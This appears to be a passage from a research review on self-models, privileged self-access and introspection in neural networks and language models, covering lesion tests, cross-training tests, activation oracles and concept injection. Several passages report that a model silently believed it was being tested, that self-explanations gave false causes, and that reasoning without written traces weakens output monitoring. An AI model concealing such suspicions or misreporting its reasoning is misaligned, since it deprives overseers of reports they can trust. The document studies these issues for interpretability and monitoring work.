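The receiver's schema added ten points when the sender also had one, but less than two points, which is within the margin of error, when the sender didn't. So there is little sign that learning to predict its own attention makes a network better at judging attention in general. It may only become better at judging networks built like itself. But no receiver got far above chance with senders that lacked a schema, so a general skill would have been hard to detect.

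A network with a schema also has more parts, and the extra complexity alone might have helped it. To check this, Farrell and colleagues compared the networks on tasks that didn't involve judging attention. Schemas made no significant difference to sorting photographs (p = 0.73) or to learning a second photograph task with most of the weights frozen, as they were in the judging task (p = 0.46). Farrell and colleagues concluded that the benefit is specific to attention.

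These null results are weak evidence. By the paper's own calculation, the second comparison had a statistical power of 0.11, so it would have detected a real difference of the observed size only about one time in nine. The networks with schemas also differed from the others in three ways, since they had the recurrent module, the mask and the training in self-prediction. A better control would keep the module and the mask but give the prediction error no weight in training. If other networks could judge the attention of these controls just as easily, self-prediction would not be the cause.

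The test of cooperation was a colouring game. On each turn, two networks choose pixels to colour in the same picture, without knowing what the other will choose. Their shared reward is

R = 0.5n / (1 + 1.7m)

where n is the number of newly coloured pixels and m is the number that both networks chose. Overlap is expensive. A turn with 20 new pixels earns 10 points if there is no overlap, but only about 2.3 if the networks overlap on two pixels.

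Over 15 runs, pairs in which both networks had schemas earned an average of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. The average overlaps, in the same order, were 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more as training went on. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema had made its owner easier to predict. But a network that colours little also leaves its partner more room, whether or not it is predictable. The complexity control doesn't rule this out, because it covered only photographs.

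A newer result differs from theirs on ordinary tasks. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, placed a module inside a transformer's attention calculation. The module compresses the attention scores into entries from a learned list of patterns, reconstructs the scores from those entries, and adds the reconstruction to the original scores. Training reduces the task error and the module's own errors together:

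L = L_task + λ(L_recon + L_VQ)

L_recon is the reconstruction error, L_VQ measures how poorly the entries fit the compressed scores, and λ sets the weight of both terms. Saxena and colleagues report higher accuracy and faster learning in image classification, where Farrell and colleagues had found no benefit.

The two modules do different jobs, however. This one reconstructs scores it has just received, which is closer to compressed copying than to prediction. Forcing the scores into a limited set of patterns may also help simply by filtering out noise. Crediting the gain to self-modelling would require showing that the same kind of compression helps less when applied to another layer.

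### Switching off a self-model

The attention schema experiments measured how well networks performed, not whether they could report on themselves. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, a December 2025 paper by Yin Jun Phua, studied a module that supplies such a report. In its first experiment, agents in a small grid world must identify which of two noisy cues has appeared and move to the matching zone. On half the trials, the agent also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. A lower value counts as a pass.

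The agent stores information in a workspace, a shared memory with four slots of 16 numbers each. The self-model takes 89 numbers as input: 64 from a second memory, 16 that summarise the workspace, the scores of seven possible actions, and the two measures of uncertainty. It converts these into 64 numbers, which in practice vary along only about two dimensions. The confidence output uses only these 64 numbers, and Phua trained it to predict whether the agent's intended answer was correct.

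For the lesion test, Phua ran each of 20 trained agents twice, first intact and then with the self-model's output set to zero. In both runs, the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, read the workspace directly.

| | Intact | Self-model set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type 2 discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when the answer is right | Constant, at about 0.54 |

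Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight and takes it to support higher-order theories, because the agent still performs the task but no longer tracks how well it is doing.

But both parts of the result follow from the agent's architecture. The policy gets no input from the self-model, so setting the self-model to zero can't directly change the agent's answers. The confidence output gets input only from the self-model, so it then always produces the same number. A constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the score is exactly 0.50, as it was for all 20 agents.

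An engineer could have predicted this from a diagram of the agent, which is why Pasquali and colleagues avoided a similar cut in their blindsight simulation.

The resemblance to blindsight is also limited. A confidence of 0.54 counts as a bet, so a typical lesioned agent bets on every trial, whereas the patient GY mostly bet low on the faint stimuli he couldn't consciously see.

Confidence stopped tracking accuracy after the lesion to the self-model, so no information was leaking to the confidence output by another route. But the test can't show that an agent needs a self-model to judge its own answers, because the designer gave these agents no other way to do it.

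Other results in the paper suggest that simpler methods might work. Phua compared the self-model with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most and is not trained to detect errors. The self-model was only 5.1 percent better than this method at predicting whether answers were correct. In one run where the self-model failed to discriminate, a linear readout of the workspace did better.

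The action scores may be informative too. If an agent scores one answer at 2 and the other at 0, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the first answer a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent, which is already a measure of confidence. The direct test would be to train agents whose confidence output takes the workspace and the action scores as input, and see whether they also reach 0.92.

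### Lesions whose results are not built in

An experimenter learns more from a lesion when the agent's wiring doesn't determine the result in advance. Piefke and colleagues' agent could use the picture, the square or both, so moving the square at random showed which it had learned to rely on.

In another task in Phua's paper, agents with a workspace but no self-model fell to 75 percent accuracy when Phua added noise to the workspace equal to about 4 percent of the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80 percent even when the noise was half as large as the signal. These agents remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the policy read the workspace directly, so the idea that the self-model filters out noise before it reaches the policy is at best an incomplete explanation.

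Training with a self-model may have made the rest of the agent more robust, or some other feature of the training may have done so. Compression alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because in a pilot with five runs, agents with an ordinary compressing layer of the same width tolerated only about 2 percent noise. Lesioning the module after training can't reveal a benefit that the rest of the agent has already gained from it. To detect that benefit, the experimenter has to train other agents without the module.

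Three further controls would make the confidence experiment more informative.

A lesion of equal size elsewhere would show whether the loss is specific to the self-model. Phua silenced the workspace, which also holds 64 numbers, while leaving the self-model on. Type 2 discrimination fell from 0.86 to 0.49, though the two figures average the runs slightly differently. So damage to the monitored state removes the agent's ability to discriminate as completely as damage to the monitor. The agents still declined to bet on only about 14 percent of trials, even with nothing in the workspace to monitor.

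Scrambling the self-model would mean giving the confidence output the self-model's state from a different trial. The input would still look normal, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, but it would be unrelated to the current answer. In Phua's tests, noise and permutation both reduced discrimination to about 0.50. This shows that the content of the signal matters, but the drop was bound to happen because the confidence output had no other input. If the confidence output could also read the workspace, the size of the drop would show how much the self-model adds.

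Swapping in a self-model from another agent would test whether the module carries information specific to its own agent. The transplant would probably fail, though, because two agents trained separately arrange their internal states differently. It is easier to show agents A and B the same cues with the same noise, and use B's confidence to predict whether A is right. Suppose A's own confidence scores 0.92 on this prediction. If B's confidence scores 0.90, both self-models are probably responding to how noisy the cue is, and A has almost no privileged access. If B's confidence scores only 0.60, A's self-model contains information about A that B's does not.

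An experimenter can also alter a self-model instead of breaking it. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, propose changing a variable that seems to act as a self-model and checking whether the system's priorities and reports both shift as predicted. In Wilterson and Graziano's game, the experimenter could shift the schema one column to the left of the window's true position. An agent that relies on the schema should then steer its window too far to the right. If the agent also had an output for reporting the window's position, it should report a position one column too far to the left. If the steering went wrong but the report stayed correct, the report would have to come from another source, such as the noise-free patch in the picture.

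## Explaining a language model with itself or with another model

Researchers have run comparisons like the one between agents A and B on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model has privileged access to itself if it can describe itself better than an outside observer with the same evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists privileged access in language models among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

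If language models have privileged access to their own internal states, engineers benefit from having a model report on itself. Otherwise, a separate model can produce equally good reports, and engineers can choose whichever design is easier to check.

### Two models trained on the same facts

The standard test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024). It asks a model to predict a property of its own answer to a hypothetical prompt. Suppose a model continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". The hypothetical question describes that prompt and asks for the second character of the model's response, so the correct prediction is "o". If the question asked for the whole response, the model could ignore the hypothetical part and answer the prompt. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

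In the cross-training test, the researchers fine-tune two different models, M1 and M2 (that is, train the finished models further on a narrower set of data), on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. Both models then predict M1's behaviour on kinds of task that neither trained on. M2 has had equivalent training on M1's behaviour, so if M1 predicts itself better than M2 does, it is probably using something that the examples don't contain.

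Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't come from one being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. But the advantage was only 0.8 points for the older GPT-3.5, and before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

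Two further results support the idea that the models used more than the examples. The examples recorded only a model's most likely answer, but on one task a fine-tuned Llama also predicted how often it would give each answer. Its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the cross-trained model. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of another model's answers. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent, although it had never trained on questions about the new behaviour.

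Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". Another model doing the same would compute its own continuation, which might be "Everest".

To simulate itself, a model only has to run its usual computation and answer a question about the result. It doesn't have to represent any of its hidden states, and an exact copy of the model could do the task equally well. Self-simulation also explains why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can't write a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer. In a forum discussion of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of its authors said it is easy to run experiments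 in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

### An outsider with the same budget

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter condition for introspection than Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had counted a model as introspecting if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the description. In Song and colleagues' counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person then wakes up, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

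On one definition, a model introspects only if its self-report is more reliable than any method a third party could use with equal or less computation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with the weights and unlimited computing power can always run a copy of the model.

Comşa and Shanahan's condition is close to the standard used so far for a reliable self-report. A report can meet that standard without privileged access, as in the example of the electrician's thermostat. Privileged access matters instead for deciding whether to ask the system itself or someone else. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which builds its own strict definition on Song and colleagues' work, contrasts dependence on internal states that outsiders can't reach with inference from public evidence.

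The dispute began with a model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. The network gives every possible token a score, z, and the probability of picking a token is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 88 percent when T is 1, 98 percent when T is 0.5, and 73 percent when T is 2.

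Comşa and Shanahan asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, but asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

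In a second experiment, other models read the same prompts and sentences and guessed the temperature. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the others, and none beat chance. Song and colleagues conclude that the models were judging the style of their sentences, and the first experiment supports this. The second experiment is weak evidence about privileged access in general, because a model can't show an advantage on a task that no model can do.

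Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about, because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so no hidden state contains it directly. A model could still detect a high temperature from words in its sentence to which it had given low probabilities. This would be harder for an outsider, which would have to estimate those probabilities, so a model that used this method could meet Song and colleagues' condition.

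### Putting an activation into another model

The experiments above concern a model's behaviour and settings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asks whether language models can learn to describe hidden states. It calls the model being described the "target" and the model describing it the "explainer".

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding and the hidden state after each layer both have 4,096 numbers. Li and colleagues could therefore insert a hidden state from the target into the explainer in place of one token's embedding. The rest of the prompt contains a question about what kind of input produces this pattern, and the explainer generates a description, such as "city names". If the two models' lists differ in length, a table of weights called a projection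 converts the target's format into the explainer's.

Training an explainer requires correct descriptions of hidden states, and there is nowhere to look these up. Li and colleagues derived theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state into a small number of components, called features, drawn from a set of about 131,000. A public catalogue called Neuronpedia has a short description of each feature, usually generated by another language model from texts that activate the feature. The explainer therefore learns to reproduce the output of an existing interpretability method, and may also learn its mistakes.

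Complete hidden states, which Li and colleagues call full activations, have no catalogue entries, so the researchers scored descriptions of them using a third model, the simulator. It read each description and predicted how strongly the hidden state would respond to each token in a text. Given the description "city names", it should predict a strong response to "Tokyo" and a weak one to "the". The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, multiplied by 100.

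All the trained explainers in the table learned from descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features. None of them trained on descriptions of full activations.

| Explainer | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target's own weights) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier sibling) | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the target after chat training) | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
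| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without explanation training | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that privileged access improves the explanations. Llama-3.1-8B explains its own full activations far better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explains them. But its sibling Llama-3-8B does equally well, with a difference of 0.4 that is within the margin of error. Llama-3-8B has different weights, so it should have done worse if the advantage depended on being the target model.

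Having representations similar to the target's seems to matter more than being the same model. The two results for the 70B model also suggest this. Before training the better version, Li and colleagues adjusted its projection to map the target's hidden states as closely as possible to the 70B model's own hidden states for the same text. The score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, although the explainer was still a different model from the target. Qwen3-8B had a random projection, so its score of 21.1 may underestimate how well it could do. Li and colleagues also report that explainers score higher when their activations resemble the target's.

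On new features, the kind of pattern used in training, other models score almost as well as the target, and the 70B model with the better projection matches it. The large gaps appear only on full activations, where even the untrained Llama beats every explainer from outside its size class or family. Its score is inflated, however, because Li and colleagues tried five input strengths and kept the best description. Most of the target's advantage on full activations therefore seems to exist before any training in explanation. A model can already partly interpret patterns in its own format, which other models have to learn to translate.

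This head start reduces the training data needed. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 44 on full activations, 89 percent of its final score, while Qwen3-8B scored about 10, 46 percent of its final score. But Llama's score was barely above the untrained model's 43.3.

### Predicting experiments on the target

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. These tasks have more definite answers than describing features does, because the researchers can run each experiment and record the result.

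In activation patching, researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and check whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The explainer receives the replacement activations and has to predict whether the answer will change, and to what. In input ablation, researchers add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer has to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what.

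| Task | Qwen3-8B explains itself | Llama-3.1-8B explains Qwen | Qwen3-8B without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Input ablation | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were fully correct. Training is necessary. Before it, Qwen predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that the hint made a difference, although it did in about half.

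Qwen's advantage over Llama in explaining Qwen is largest for input ablation, where the explainer receives only text, so the advantage there can't come from reading an inserted activation more easily. Self-simulation is a likelier explanation, because a model that starts with Qwen's weights can work out roughly what Qwen would answer without the hint. These results also don't show whether the explainer has to be the same model or only a similar one, since Llama was the only other model compared. An earlier Qwen model of the same size might have done just as well.

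### A monitor that starts as a copy

In all these experiments, a fine-tuned copy of the target model explains the frozen original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Architecturally, the explainer is a separate monitor that starts from the target's weights. Training it doesn't change the target, and its output doesn't affect the target's behavior.

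The copy can also describe states that the target was never in. In one test, Li and colleagues subtracted one hidden state from another and asked the copy to describe the difference, which it did as usual. The difference was meaningful in this test, but the copy would also describe a meaningless pattern, much as the betting monitors would bet on one.

In a version of the experiment that comes closer to a single network, Li and colleagues left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. This version scored 50.6 on full activations, about the same as full retraining. An engineer could keep one set of original weights in memory and switch on the added weights only when someone wants an explanation. This resembles the digit classifier with frozen weights and trainable report units, except that the added weights affect the explainer's whole computation.

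If a model trains on descriptions of itself while its weights change, the descriptions may go out of date. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that training on outdated descriptions teaches the wrong skill. If a description refers to a state that no longer occurs in the model, the model can only reduce its error by guessing the description from the surrounding text.

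Geiping took each label from the same run of the network that training then corrected. The main questions were about models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. A typical question was which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". The models learned to answer many of these questions, but not all. When the correct answer had changed during training, they mostly gave the new one. Geiping places Li and colleagues' method midway between a self-report and an external decoder.

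Another way to deal with the problem is to stop the model from changing. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how prompt edits affect behaviour, fine-tuned a model to answer questions about itself and penalised changes to its ordinary responses. The model's behaviour stayed almost the same, so it was still describing nearly the same model that had produced the labels. The penalty did not improve its predictions, but developers could use this method to add self-reports to a finished model with little change to how it behaves for users.

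### Why the 2026 results conflict

Two other studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about privileged access. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage for self-explanations in models without any special training. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

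gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20 percent. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5).

Most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. For GPT-5, self-explanations produced a gain of 35.9 percent, and other models' explanations produced 31.7 percent. Across the five families, other models' explanations produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain from self-explanations. The other models were also at a disadvantage that the cross-training test avoids, because they had not been trained on the target's behaviour. A model that generally gives a lot of weight to age may mention age in its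 explanations because of the same tendency, without any access to how it reached a particular answer.

Between 5 and 15 percent of self-explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

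Karvonen and colleagues ran the full cross-training test and found no advantage. Their system looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

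Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained to answer yes-or-no questions, drawn from experiments, about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. Each was trained separately on about 24,000 questions about itself and the same number about the other, which produced four trained models. For each model being predicted, the other model did as well as the model itself. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and only read the transcripts.

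| Study | What the models describe | What the outsider gets | Advantage of the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of a short answer | The same training examples | 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama, 0.8 for GPT-3.5 |
| Li and colleagues | A full activation | The same training labels | 16 to 37 points over Qwen and the 70B model, none over the sibling |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of a hint | The same training labels | 25 points |
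| Mayne and colleagues | The reasons for an answer | The question and the answer, without training | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of a prompt edit on a free-form response | The same training labels | None |
| Song and colleagues | Sampling temperature | The same prompt and sentence | None, with everyone at chance |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result on hints, which came from nearly the same pair of models. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on hint questions with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They also suggest that varied questions need more training data. Both models may have to learn how the target generally behaves before the target can benefit from anything it alone can access.

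The type of question may also explain part of the difference. A model can compute a single letter or word internally, so self-simulation can help it predict a multiple-choice answer or the next country in a list. It can't internally produce 30 long responses to an edited prompt and count how many contain a mistake. For that, it has to reason from the text, as any other model would, and Claude Opus 4.8's strong performance suggests that the text was enough to reach the trained models' scores. This explanation would also fit the models' failure to predict their own stories. It doesn't account for the lack of an advantage on Binder and colleagues' hint questions, so fragility remains a possibility.

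A cross-training test with a closely related model would help explain the positive results. If Llama-3-8B could predict Llama-3.1-8B's short answers as well as Llama-3.1-8B can, the advantage would come from similar weights, as it seems to for full activations. Engineers could then get the same benefit by building a separate monitor from a model closely related to the target.

### Models that turn activations into text

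Several groups now train separate models to read activations. An activation oracle is a language model that receives a target model's activations and a question in ordinary language, then answers the question. The user chooses the question and which part of the text the activations come from.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, which needs no question or labels. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text description. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

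The reward makes the descriptions carry information about the activation, but it doesn't require them to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "Paris" whenever the target was processing a question about tax, and the reconstructor learned this code, the reconstruction could be excellent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in three Claude models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

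Karvonen and colleagues tested both kinds of decoder, as well as sparse autoencoder features with written descriptions, on 1,294 claims about whether an edit would change Gemma 3's behaviour. A predictor model read the transcript and could consult one of the tools up to five times. The scores are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
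|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The predictors did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated a causal link between them in only 3 of the 479 cases where one existed.

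Sometimes a description gave the predictor information it could not have got from the prompt. For example, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that idea but never the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the context.

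In another case, the descriptions were plausible but false. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was generating examples of famous streamers, such as Ninja. The predictor relied on them and dropped its correct answer.

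Self-explanations can mislead in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain the causes of their own behaviour at length. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific but false claims about what would change the behaviour. A model can evidently invent causes even when it starts from the target's own weights or is itself the target.

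The decoders' earlier successes came partly because the problems were easier. In many audits, researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and then test whether a tool can find it. The secret word tends to show up in the activations but appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. Ordinary behaviour is harder to explain because its causes are usually already in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out which part matters. Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

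They acknowledge a limitation of their test. Anyone who can run the target model can see what a prompt edit does without a decoder. Decoders would be most useful for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model silently suspected it was being tested. A decoder's success or failure with prompt edits is only indirect evidence of how well it would answer those questions.

Developers increasingly need answers to such questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect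 a model's activations directly.

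## Self-reports made within a single language model

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders use one model to describe another's internal states. A developer can instead ask a model to describe its own. The model then uses the same weights for its ordinary work and for the report, as the fifteen-output digit classifier does.

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so a fluent self-report is weak evidence that a model can detect its own states. In many of the experiments below, researchers therefore put a known state into the model and check whether the report matches it.

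### Four criteria for an introspective report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria. Two of these are that the report is accurate and that it is grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. Together, these two match the standard used so far for a reliable self-report. A model's report that it is a transformer is accurate, but it may not be grounded, because the model may only be repeating something it learned in training.

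The third criterion, internality, is that the state must not influence the report through the model's own output. By rereading its strange earlier answers, a model might work out that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, but anyone else who read those answers could do the same.

The fourth criterion is metacognitive representation. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that is now the most likely word. The report is accurate and grounded, but the model need not have represented that it was having a thought about love. Lindsey requires such an internal representation, and notes that others call it a higher-order thought. The criterion therefore resembles Rosenthal's theory, except that a single network contains both the higher-order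 thought and the thought it is about.

Lindsey's fourth criterion requires a model to represent its own state internally, and Lindsey tests this only indirectly, by asking models whether they notice an unexpected thought. An urge to say "love" isn't enough for a model to answer that question. An engineer who only needs a reliable report could do without this criterion, because "I am thinking about love" would still be true and caused by the state it describes.

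### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main method is concept injection. To inject "dust", the experimenter first records the model's hidden state at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about dust." The experimenter then subtracts the average hidden state for the same request with other words in place of "dust". The result is a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents what is specific to dust.

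In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the answer, the experimenter adds sv to the hidden state h at the chosen layer, where s is the injection strength. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

Another model grades the answers. To count as a success, an answer must be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It must also report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that the tested model can't have inferred the injection from its own words.

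Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Other Claude models mostly did worse. The publicly released versions gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which suggests a true rate below about 3 percent. Some variants trained to avoid refusing requests had high false-alarm rates. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also gave many false alarms, and none named the right concept more often than it gave a false alarm.

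Lindsey tested whether the injection had made the models more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. He also tested whether the model was claiming a detection only as an excuse to talk about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

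In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's wording, but the model did not report it. Even successful answers contain details that nobody can check, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

In a more natural test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's states before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This is good evidence of grounding, because the model's judgement depended on its earlier states. It also means that someone who can alter those states can make the model misreport its intentions.

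### Replications in open models

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six models that accept images as well as text. In each trial, the model had to name the main object in a picture, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought. As a comparison, the researchers made the same injections but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind.

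The table gives the results for trials with a blank grey picture. The fourth column counts only trials in which the model reported an injection, gave the exact word and didn't claim to see the concept in the picture.

| Model | Reports an injected concept | Reports a random injection | Names the concept as a thought | Gives it as the first word that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
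| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Did not follow the instruction |

Gemma named the concept, either exactly or with a close match, in 35 percent of trials. It gave only 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. It was the only model that named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind.

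Qwen3-VL-8B often noticed an injection but could rarely say what it was. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's argument in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. They argue that models name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise describes detection as far more reliable than identification. Gemma's results are harder to explain this way, but the model may have had a habitual answer to the question about the first word, strong enough to hide a weak push towards the concept. Asking it to guess a secret word might be a better comparison.

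Gemma's performance depended heavily on the test conditions. When the picture showed an unrelated object, the share of injections it detected fell from 44.7 to 15.3 percent, and its rate of correct reports fell from 34.7 to 2.7 percent. With a blank picture and an injection twice as strong, Gemma said in 51 percent of trials that it could see the injected concept. The injected state still caused these reports, but Gemma misidentified the source.

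The false-alarm rate was just as unstable. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 percent of the pictures of objects, although nobody had injected one. It typically named a concept associated with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

### Monitoring itself or noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that such experiments don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The model must have privileged access, meaning that the report can't be produced from the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations.

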